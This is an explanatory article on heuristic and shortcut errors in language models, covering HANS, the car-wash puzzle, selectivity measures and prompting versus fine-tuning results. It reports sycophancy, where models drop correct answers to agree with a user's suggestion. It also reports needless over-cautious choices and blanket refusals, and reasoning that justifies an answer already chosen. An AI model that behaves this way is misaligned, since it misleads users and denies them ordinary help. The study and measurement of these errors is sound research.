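# Reducing heuristic and shortcut errors in language models by prompting and fine-tuning

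## Heuristics, shortcuts and the two ways to change a model's answers

A heuristic error is a wrong answer that comes from a rule which usually works but fails in the case at hand. People often make such errors, for example by walking to a nearby shop because it is close when the errand is to fetch a wardrobe. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them too. A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word is, using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Rules such as "short distance, so walk" form in the weights during training, without a programmer writing them, because they are right most of the time. Since at least 2019, researchers have looked for ways to stop language models from applying such rules where they are wrong.

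A shortcut is a feature that correlated with the right answer in the training data and that the model still relies on where the correlation no longer holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for the decision rule itself, which does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. A cue is text in the prompt (whatever the user or developer gives the model to read) that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. Either a shortcut learned in training or a cue in the prompt can lead to a heuristic error.

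Many researchers call these errors "bias", a word that psychology and computer science do not always use in the same way. *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues, 2026) compares the assumptions that the two disciplines make about bias. Bias here means a systematic error of judgement, one that goes in the same direction each time. Social stereotypes are included only as one case, in which a person's gender or nationality serves as the shortcut.

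### A rule learned from a dataset

The classic demonstration uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the sentences, or by following a much simpler rule of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Swapping the two nouns in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge". The rule still answers yes, but the second sentence no longer follows from the first.

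McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS out of such swaps. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, made from templates, that cover the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. They tested four models trained on MNLI, the standard dataset for the task. One was BERT, then among the best language models and tiny by 2026 standards. All four scored well on MNLI's test questions. On the HANS pairs that contradict the rules, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the only difference was that the subject and object had changed places ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor").

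The pairs are somewhat hard for people too, and crowd workers answered only 76% correctly. But their accuracy was about the same whether the correct answer was yes (75%) or no (77%). Almost all of the models' mistakes were on just one of these two types of pair, which difficulty alone does not explain.

### A cue in the prompt

Many models that correctly answer C to a multiple-choice question switch to B when the line "I believe the answer is B" is added above the question, even though the line contains no argument. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

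In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) describe a suggested answer as competing with the model's own preference. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and B 0.20. C then leads by the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.20, about 1.25. A suggestion of B that reduces this lead by 1.0 leaves C narrowly ahead, while one that reduces it by 1.5 flips the answer to B. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). On general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, adding "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong letter flipped the answers of the finished chat models and their intermediate training versions on 12 to 52% of items. Much of the effect doesn't require an opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't favour B, yet it had between half and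 all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

Larger and commercial models showed the same weakness in earlier tests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants with questions in which the user suggested an answer but added "but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected. A user's suggestion can also help. In *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulates a student asking for feedback, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by 14.7% when the student proposed the right answer and fell by 15% when the student proposed a wrong one. A remedy that made models ignore everything their users believe would therefore remove the benefit along with the harm. Sharma and colleagues concede that it is not simple to decide how far a model should change its answer when a user disagrees.

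### A tempting everyday answer

In February 2026, social media users began sharing a short puzzle: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The puzzle doesn't state this requirement, but it does state the distance, and 50 metres is close enough to walk for most errands. Most models recommend walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, describe the trap as a conspicuous detail that an unstated condition overrules. They point out that walking becomes right again if the errand is to buy a gift card at the same car wash.

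The answer is somewhat less obvious to people than the jokes suggested. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post for the software company Opper, Wunderlich had 10,000 people asked the question, and 71.5% chose to drive.

With HANS, McCoy and colleagues could count the training examples that favoured the rule. Nobody has done an equivalent count for the car wash example. The walking rule plausibly comes from ordinary advice about short trips in the training text, but this is an inference from how models answer.

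### Neither ignorance nor chance

A model that has never seen a fact will get it wrong however the question is phrased, and the remedy is to supply the fact. When the error comes from a heuristic, the model can often produce the fact in other circumstances. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), models rejected plainly false statements when nobody endorsed them, but tended to agree with the same statements when the prompt added that the user agreed. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues note that BERT did well on grammatical tests that require telling a subject from an object, yet scored zero on examples that swapped the two.

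The evidence that models have the relevant knowledge when they fail is a little weaker for everyday traps. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that invite calculation. When they asked models that had failed about the same fact without the surrounding task, the models often supplied it. But this probe used only answers in which the model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so it cannot rule out ignorance in the answers that never raised the problem.

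Random errors are easier to separate from heuristic errors. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Random errors vary between runs, so asking ten times and taking the majority answer will remove most of them. A heuristic pushes answers in one direction, so all ten runs can return the same wrong answer. Some errors are mixed, because the heuristic determines the answer on some runs but not on others. A single run is a very poor way to tell random errors from heuristic ones.

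### Why training produces such rules

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers in the training data. Relying on a feature that usually predicts the answer lowers the loss quickly, so training reinforces it. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model that followed the rule would be right on 89% of them. The 261 exceptions are less than 0.1% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so getting them right would lower the loss very little. A model can also get about half of the exceptions right with a second shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, and "not" is enough to signal the answer.

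The effect is easy to produce on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered a set of restaurant reviews so that every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned. Models can learn shortcuts from rewards as well as from labels. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports AI agents that learned to call a software tool in response to a certain cue, whether or not the task needed the tool.

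Removing one shortcut does not guarantee that the model will use the intended rule. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures where both the background and a watermark predicted the label, and found that the classifiers relied much more on the background than on the watermark. They warn that removing a weak shortcut without knowing about a strong one may make the model rely even more on the strong one.

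### Changing the prompt

A prompting method changes only the text the model receives. The simplest is a warning, such as "questions like this one often tempt people to answer from the distance alone". A procedure gives the model steps to follow. For example, one prompt that Li and colleagues tried asks the model to list, before answering, the conditions that must hold for the user's goal to succeed. A worked example shows a similar question with its solution. In self-revision, the model answers and is then asked, in a second request, to check and rewrite its answer.

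Procedures can work without adding information, because every word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested a template on the car-wash question that makes the model write down the situation and the task first. In 20 runs of one version, 17 answers were correct, and in all 17 the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there. Twenty runs, sorted after the fact, are weak evidence for a mechanism, but the explanation fits how these models generate text.

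Anyone with access to a chat window can easily try prompting. But the extra text goes into every request, long procedures slow the answer down, and self-revision needs at least one more pass. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever rule the model learned is still there, and nothing counteracts it when a prompt lacks the warning.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights until the model gives such answers. To correct a heuristic error, they would include many cases where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

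Preference training starts with people (or another model) marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the version Sharma and colleagues describe, a separate preference model learns from these marks to score any answer, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that score highly. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers, each answer gets a reward, and the weights shift towards higher-reward answers. Reinforcement learning does not need human preferences. Where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, the reward can be based on whether the answer is right.

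These methods also shape the errors in the first place. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public set of human preferences and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this finding, since ties were common and the largest preference for agreement often appeared where agreeing was appropriate. Yao and colleagues found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before fine-tuning. In their tests, fine-tuning added a tendency to drop a correct answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

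Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, a supply of suitable examples or rewards, and computing time. Afterwards, the model needs no extra text in the prompt. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, because the same weights serve every task. McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS. This removed nearly all the HANS failures, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4%. The MNLI accuracy of the simplest model, which could not represent word order, fell from 72.4 to 66.0%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tested models that read both images and text, found that training on synthetic examples helped against misleading patterns the models had not seen before, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

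### Two hypotheses

Research on these remedies tests two hypotheses. The first is that a model avoids an error after being told about it. This requires that the model can produce the missing fact and that the warning makes it do so, rather than acting as one more cue. For example, a prompt that warns against trusting short distances might just make the model recommend driving more often, whether or not the question involves a gift card.

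The other hypothesis is that a model trained against an error also avoids it in new cases. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some sentence types out of the extra training and testing the model on them afterwards. BERT handled some of these types well but scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was yes. The training set still contained many passive sentences where the right answer was no, and BERT had apparently learned to answer no to passive sentences.

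## Measuring whether an error has been reduced

After BERT's extra training, McCoy and colleagues tested it on passive sentences where the right answer was yes as well as ones where it was no. They included both kinds, so they noticed that BERT had developed a new habit of answering no to passive sentences. If they had tested only sentences where no was correct, the extra training would have appeared to fix the error.

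The car-wash question has the same weakness, because a model that recommends driving for every errand gets it right without considering where the car needs to be. To find out whether a warning or extra training has reduced the error, researchers also have to ask about errands where walking is right.

### Accuracy on trap questions

A trap question is one where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Most tests of everyday traps measure heuristic errors by asking many trap questions and counting the correct answers. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* used the car-wash question partly because it has only one correct answer. That makes grading easy, but it also gives full marks to a model that always says "drive".

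Wu and colleagues' requests also all contain a trap. Their scoring is stricter, because a model passes only if it names the actual problem, so a blanket refusal fails. But the test contains no sensible requests, so it would not penalize a model that had become suspicious of every request.

Checking whether a model gives the right reason is of limited use, because a model can give either the right reason or the right answer without the other. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study of the car-wash question, used keyword patterns to look for both. In one condition, 6 of 20 responses correctly recommended driving, but only 2 of those 6 mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. Five other responses mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

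### Paired tests and selectivity

A paired test consists of two nearly identical questions with different right answers. In the car wash example, the right answer is "drive" in the trap version, where the goal is to wash the car, and "walk" in the trap-free version, where the goal is to buy a gift card. *The Model Says Walk*, by Li and colleagues, is built around this comparison and defines the measures used here.

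Call driving the cautious option, meaning the one that the hidden condition makes necessary. Let pA be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option in the trap version, where it is right. Let pR be the rate at which it chooses the same option in the trap-free version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0. Always saying "walk" or tossing a coin also gives 0. A negative value means the model chooses the cautious option more often when that option is wrong than when it is right.

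Models can fail a paired test in two ways. Over-activation is choosing the cautious option when nothing requires it, such as telling someone to drive 50 metres for a gift card, and its rate is pR. Under-activation is missing the hidden condition when it applies, such as telling someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car, and its rate is 1 − pA.

Balanced accuracy puts selectivity on the familiar scale of a test score. It is the average of the accuracy on trap versions, pA, and the accuracy on trap-free versions, 1 − pR:

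balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that ignores the relevant fact gets 0.5, whatever its favourite answer is.

Li and colleagues claim only that selectivity measures whether the answer changes with the relevant fact, not how the model arrives at the answer. Selectivity also doesn't show which error a model makes, so pA and pR need to appear beside it.

### How far trap accuracy overstates performance

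Accuracy on trap questions is simply pA. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives the amount by which a trap-only test overstates the model's performance:

pA − (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

Since pR is over-activation and 1 − pA is under-activation, the gap is half of over-activation minus under-activation.

The model that always says "drive" has an over-activation of 1 and an under-activation of 0, so the gap is 0.5. Its trap accuracy is 100% and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is a less extreme case. In tests that Li and colleagues ran in July 2026, it chose the cautious option in all trap versions (pA = 1.00) and in 18% of trap-free versions (pR = 0.18), so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was 0.91. The gap is half the difference between its over-activation (0.18) and its under-activation (0), or 0.09, so its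 perfect trap score overstated its paired performance by nine percentage points.

Trap accuracy can also be lower than balanced accuracy. A model that always says "walk" scores 0% on trap questions, even though it answers half of the questions in the pairs correctly. The two measures agree when both kinds of error are equally common. Whether trap-only tests overstate a model's accuracy is therefore an empirical question that depends on the errors it makes.

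The same arithmetic applies to a remedy. Suppose a warning raises the rate of "drive" answers from 0.70 to 0.85 on trap questions and from 0.10 to 0.25 on trap-free ones. Trap accuracy rises by 15 points, but selectivity, the difference between the two rates, stays at 0.60. The warning makes the model answer "drive" more often without making it better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Some studies of sycophancy address a similar problem by measuring both how often a correct suggestion helps a model (helpful-cue following) and how often a wrong one misleads it (harmful-cue following).

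### Varying the distance

With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Li and colleagues could measure the preference for walking much more finely than by comparing a pair of situations. They tested Qwen3 in four sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. After each question they appended the word "Final:" and recorded the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the "walk" probability to the "drive" probability, so a positive score means the model favours walking.

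With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 ("walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive") to +13.8 (about a million times as likely). Larger models did not do consistently better. Two other scenarios, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, gave similar results. Across all three scenarios, the six models got 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18.

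Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking is right if it is near and driving if it is far. If a model used the fact that the car must be at the car wash, its car-wash scores would favour driving at every distance and change little. None of the seven models showed this pattern. Their preference for walking fell with distance along a similar S-shaped curve for both the car wash and the coffee shop. The car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

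This means the need for the car did influence the models, but as one consideration to weigh against the short distance. The six models that failed favoured walking until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B weighed the two in the same way, but it answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was just +0.9, and the car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, enough to make it favour driving at every distance. If tested only on the original question, it would have looked like the one model that understood the problem.

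The correlations of at least 0.80 that Li and colleagues report for all 21 combinations of model and scenario are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The absence of any flat curve is stronger evidence. Even so, a model can have a sloping curve and still choose correctly at every value, as most did when Li and colleagues varied a price or the distance over which someone has to carry a heavy purchase. Li and colleagues also read the answer straight after the question, so the model cannot write out any reasoning first.

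Another experiment replaced either the distance or the goal in the question with other text. Replacing the distance moved every model towards driving, while replacing the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. An earlier version of the paper emphasized this result and reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The current version adds that the ratio is only 1.2 to 19 with neutral replacement text, and treats the experiment as only suggestive.

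### Five hundred prompts

The car wash example could be an isolated case, so Li and colleagues wrote a broader set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark. Each scenario has a feature that makes one choice tempting, such as closeness, low cost, or a name that sounds right (a petrol station when the car has a flat tyre), and an unstated condition that makes that choice fail. In "presence" scenarios, such as the car wash, an object has to be at the destination. In others, the means cannot do the job, a precondition is violated, the business does not offer the service, or a necessary step is missing.

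The set contains 142 trap questions and 141 rewrites with the trap removed. Another 90 prompts vary the strength of the tempting feature, 97 vary how openly they state the condition, and 30 contain no conflict. Li and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 14 models and used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade the answers.

On the everyday trap questions, the models averaged 84.2% accuracy, ranging from 70.6% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 93.5% (Kimi K2.5). Presence scenarios were much harder, averaging 61.5% compared with 82 to 93% for the other types. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on them, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%. In 19 scenarios that each had three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the wrong answer was most tempting to 84.3% when it was least tempting.

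When the trap was removed, 11 of the 14 models did worse, and average accuracy fell to 73.9%. Some models may get trap questions right by being cautious about everything, which could explain the drop. The drop could also come from the grader or from other changes in wording, since the rewrites changed more than the relevant fact. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and in an audit of 100 pairs, only 4 met the standard for a minimal pair that Li and colleagues later adopted.

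### One hundred minimal pairs

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by one small edit. In one scenario, "couch" becomes "lamp", so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. The question and answer options stay the same, and the two versions differ in length by at most two words.

A paired test also needs right answers that people agree on. Five raters from a pool of 22 trained volunteers judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. For each version, at least four of the five had to prefer the same option, and the preferred option had to differ between the two versions. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed. Some plausible traps turned out to be debatable. For example, household bleach can chlorinate a swimming pool, and many jewellers replace watch batteries.

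Li and colleagues fixed the selection rule before they queried any model. They afterwards lowered the required naturalness rating from 4 to 3 out of 5, because the stricter limit would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. They based this change on the ratings alone. Because of the lower limit, some of the texts are a little stilted.

Each of ten models then answered every version seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options so that a simple program could read the answers.

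| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement by trap accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
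| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.03 |

All ten models chose the cautious option when it was not needed more often than they missed a real trap, so trap accuracy overstated every model's performance. The rankings also changed under balanced accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from first to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth.

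The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, and nine of the ten models scored lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, but its 95% interval (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure is somewhat too high, because they used the same ratings to select the scenarios and excluded those on which the raters disagreed.

These errors are mostly systematic, not random. Based on each model's most frequent answer, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 scenarios and never chose the tempting option in both. Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious option in both versions of 39 scenarios and the tempting option in both versions of 19. Only one model reversed the correct pattern, and it did so in only one scenario.

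The original car-wash failure also persisted. In presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of trap versions and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, though GPT-5.4 scored 100% on all four other types and Llama 4 Scout on three of them. Over-activation was spread fairly evenly across all types, at 19 to 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence trap right, so a remedy that makes them more cautious would not improve their results on those traps and might well make their existing errors more common.

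Li and colleagues also added a clause to the trap version that states the missing fact without giving the answer, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, left Llama 4 Scout's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered GPT-OSS-120B's. So the models can use the fact when it is stated, which gives some hope that a prompt might get them to supply it themselves.

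### Testing prompts with pairs

Li and colleagues tried this on four of the models. Before each question, they instructed the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed (precondition listing), or to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires (goal decomposition). They had preregistered the twelve resulting comparisons (three instructions on four models), meaning that they committed to the analysis beforehand.

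They also tried a fourth instruction that was not preregistered. It asks the model to imagine that the most conspicuous place or resource in the question is missing, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | −0.013 | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
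| Precondition listing | +0.027 | −0.010 | −0.044 | −0.019 |
| Goal decomposition | +0.010 | +0.041 | −0.014 | −0.056 |
| Imagine it absent | +0.026 | −0.311 | +0.009 | −0.070 |

With twelve comparisons, one or two may look impressive by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the instruction had no effect. Li and colleagues adjusted their p-values with the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. Only the effect of goal decomposition on DeepSeek R1 remained statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0032 before correction and 0.038 after. Goal decomposition raised that model's selectivity by 0.041, from 0.843 to about 0.88, mainly because the model caught more traps.

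The two comparisons with the next-lowest p-values were both losses. GPT-OSS-120B was less selective with goal decomposition because it missed more traps, and GPT-5.4 was less selective with precondition listing because it chose the cautious option more often when nothing required caution. Neither loss was significant after the correction, so both may be due to chance.

The "imagine it absent" instruction did far more damage on DeepSeek R1, where selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model's accuracy on trap versions fell by only 0.003, but its rate of needless caution rose by 0.308, from about 0.12 to 0.43. Perhaps the model treated the imagined absence as real and planned around it. A test made only of trap questions would have missed the damage.

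Li and colleagues tested one wording of each instruction on four models, and they say the results do not settle what prompting can do in general. Two of the four models had little or no room to improve on trap questions, since Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 100% and DeepSeek R1 scored 96%. Llama 4 Scout, which had the most room to improve, was not among the four.

### Why the verdict on prompting changed

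The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported gains of 6 to 9 points from prompting with the instruction now called precondition listing. That version called the instruction "goal decomposition", a name the current version gives to a different prompt.

On the 500-prompt benchmark, the instruction raised GPT-5.4's score from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three models tested, did not improve. Asking the models to think step by step produced smaller gains of 4.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 for Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the instruction's gains came from listing the conditions. On the minimal pairs, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044.

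One problem with the earlier scores is that they combine all 500 prompts, including those that state the condition openly or have no trap. Llama 4 Scout's combined score rose, but its score on the 142 trap questions, which the instruction was supposed to help with, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain must have come entirely from the other prompts.

The earlier scores also counted a prompt as solved only if all ten runs were right. This rule does not separate better judgement from greater consistency. A model that is right on 90% of runs will get all ten right about 35% of the time, and one that is right on 95% of runs will do so about 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a large gain in reasoning. The rule also affected whether stronger temptations appeared to cause more errors. They did not reliably do so under the ten-out-of-ten rule, but they do in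 the current analysis of individual runs.

A net gain can also hide new errors. Wu and colleagues express a prompt's effect as the share of answers it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. A gain of 9 points could mean that the prompt corrected 9% of answers and made none wrong, or corrected 20% and made 11% wrong. Selectivity reveals a shift towards caution, but counting the answers that changed in each direction requires comparing them question by question.

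The minimal pairs do not prove that the original gains were entirely an artefact, because the questions were different and the models chose between two options on the pairs but wrote free answers on the 500 prompts. When Li and colleagues switched off Gemini 3.1 Pro's usual reasoning before answering, its score on the 500 prompts fell from 74.6 to 58.4%, and precondition listing raised it to 71.2%. This early result has not been tested with pairs. Listing the conditions may still help models that do not reason first, but the score has the same faults as the others, so it is not good evidence of better judgement.

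### When the grader knows about the trap

Researchers often use another language model to grade free-form answers. For the 500 prompts, the grader was given the question, the right answer, the tempting answer and a description of the hidden condition. Two people regraded 300 responses and agreed with the grader 89.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (92.0%). On questions with the trap removed, however, agreement with the grader dropped to 86.8% for one person and 74.7% for the other.

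Li and colleagues examined this by having a second grader, GPT-5.4, mark a sample of answers to the minimal pairs. The answers were choices between two options, so a program had already determined which were correct. When GPT-5.4 received the description of the trap along with the trap-free question, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong, as well as all 24 wrong answers. It applied the condition in the description, for example that an object was too heavy to carry, even though the object in the trap-free question was a lamp. Such a grader would give every model a score close to zero on trap-free questions, and the score would not show whether a remedy had made models more or less selective.

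This test was harsher than the original grading, in which the description for trap-free questions said that the condition had been removed. It shows how badly a wrong description can mislead a grader, but not how many of the original grades were wrong. Li and colleagues fixed the problem by giving GPT-5.4 the same neutral grading instructions for every version. Its verdicts then matched the program's on all 480 answers that the program could read.

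Forced choice almost eliminates the need for a grader, since at least 99.3% of each model's responses followed the required format. But as Li and colleagues note, it also limits how a model can answer. In ordinary use, an assistant can say "drive if you're washing the car, walk if you only need a gift card", but it can't give that answer when it must choose between A and B. The scores are also for the model versions available in July 2026, and companies update their models often, so models with the same names may score differently later.

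## Whether models can recognise their own errors

The models that Li and colleagues tested did much better on trap questions when the prompt stated the missing fact. People seldom state it in ordinary use, because anyone who had thought of it would not need to ask. The model therefore has to detect the problem without help.

### Four abilities

"Recognising an error" can mean four things. A model might describe a bias in general, for example by explaining that people tend to favour the first option they read. It might also predict that it will show this bias itself, detect the bias in a particular answer, or correct that answer.

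A model can describe a bias well and still be unable to correct it. Suppose a small model correctly explains position bias to a user, who then asks, "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The model answers "the Danube", the first option, and repeats the answer when asked to check it. The model can produce the explanation just from having seen texts about position bias in training, but to correct its answer it has to retrieve the two lengths and compare them, and being able to explain the bias doesn't ensure that it does so.

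In psychology, metacognition is the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, separates monitoring (judging how well one is doing) from control (acting on that judgement). Predicting and detecting a bias are forms of monitoring, and correcting an answer is a form of control. A model can describe a bias in general terms without doing either.

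### The argument for telling models about their errors

The argument has three premises: the model has the knowledge it needs to answer correctly, it can detect when its answer conflicts with that knowledge, and detecting the conflict changes the answer.

The remedy depends on which premise fails. A model that lacks the relevant fact needs to be given it. A model that has the fact but doesn't detect the conflict might benefit from a prompt that warns of the bias by name. If a model detects the conflict and still keeps its answer, a warning adds little, and further training may be the only option.

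### Models that contradict facts they know

The best evidence that models have the relevant knowledge comes from questions like the one about the rivers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of comparison, including mountain heights, city populations and the hotness of peppers. They asked for each comparison in six phrasings and in both orders, and separately asked for the two numbers. If a model gives 2,850 km for the Danube and 6,650 km for the Nile, its own numbers imply that the Nile is longer, whatever it answers when asked to compare them.

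For all ten models, the ranking implied by the numbers they gave was right substantially more often than their direct answer. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparisons. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse than those models at direct comparisons.

Many of the wrong choices come from three heuristics: favouring the item in a particular position in the question, the more famous item, or the item whose name is more closely associated with words such as "longest". To measure them, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions so that each heuristic pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then divided a model's accuracy when a heuristic was right by its accuracy when that heuristic was wrong. A ratio of 1 means the heuristic has no effect.

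Order had a larger effect than fame or word association in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2, meaning it was about twice as likely to be right when the correct item was in the position the model preferred. The ratios were 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The same calculation for the models' own numbers gave about 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than those numbers.

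Larger models were also better at choosing when to use their knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues looked at questions where a model's numerical estimates favoured one item and the surface cues favoured the other. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their estimates when the two estimates were far apart, which is when even a rough estimate is safe to use. The gap between the estimates (on a logarithmic scale) was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when these models followed the estimates than when they followed the cues. For models with 1 billion parameters the difference was 0.04, so they followed the cues about as readily when their estimates were far apart as when they were close.

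The scoring may account for some of the gap between what the models know and what they choose. When a reply contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the truth. It also used only the most confident of three numerical replies, whereas the score for direct comparisons includes every phrasing. Both decisions make the numerical answers look more accurate. The scoring is a weaker explanation for why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did poorly on direct comparisons, since the larger models were scored the same way.

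Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their answers also agreed with their own numbers more often, by nearly the same amount, but agreement was still well below 100%. In a sample of the written reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues found many cases where the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. So the first premise holds for many of these facts, but a model doesn't always use what it knows, even when it can write the numbers down before answering.

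### Models that describe their own behaviour

Models can sometimes report tendencies that nobody has described to them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring risky gambles, without training them to talk about that behaviour. The models could still describe what they had learned to do.

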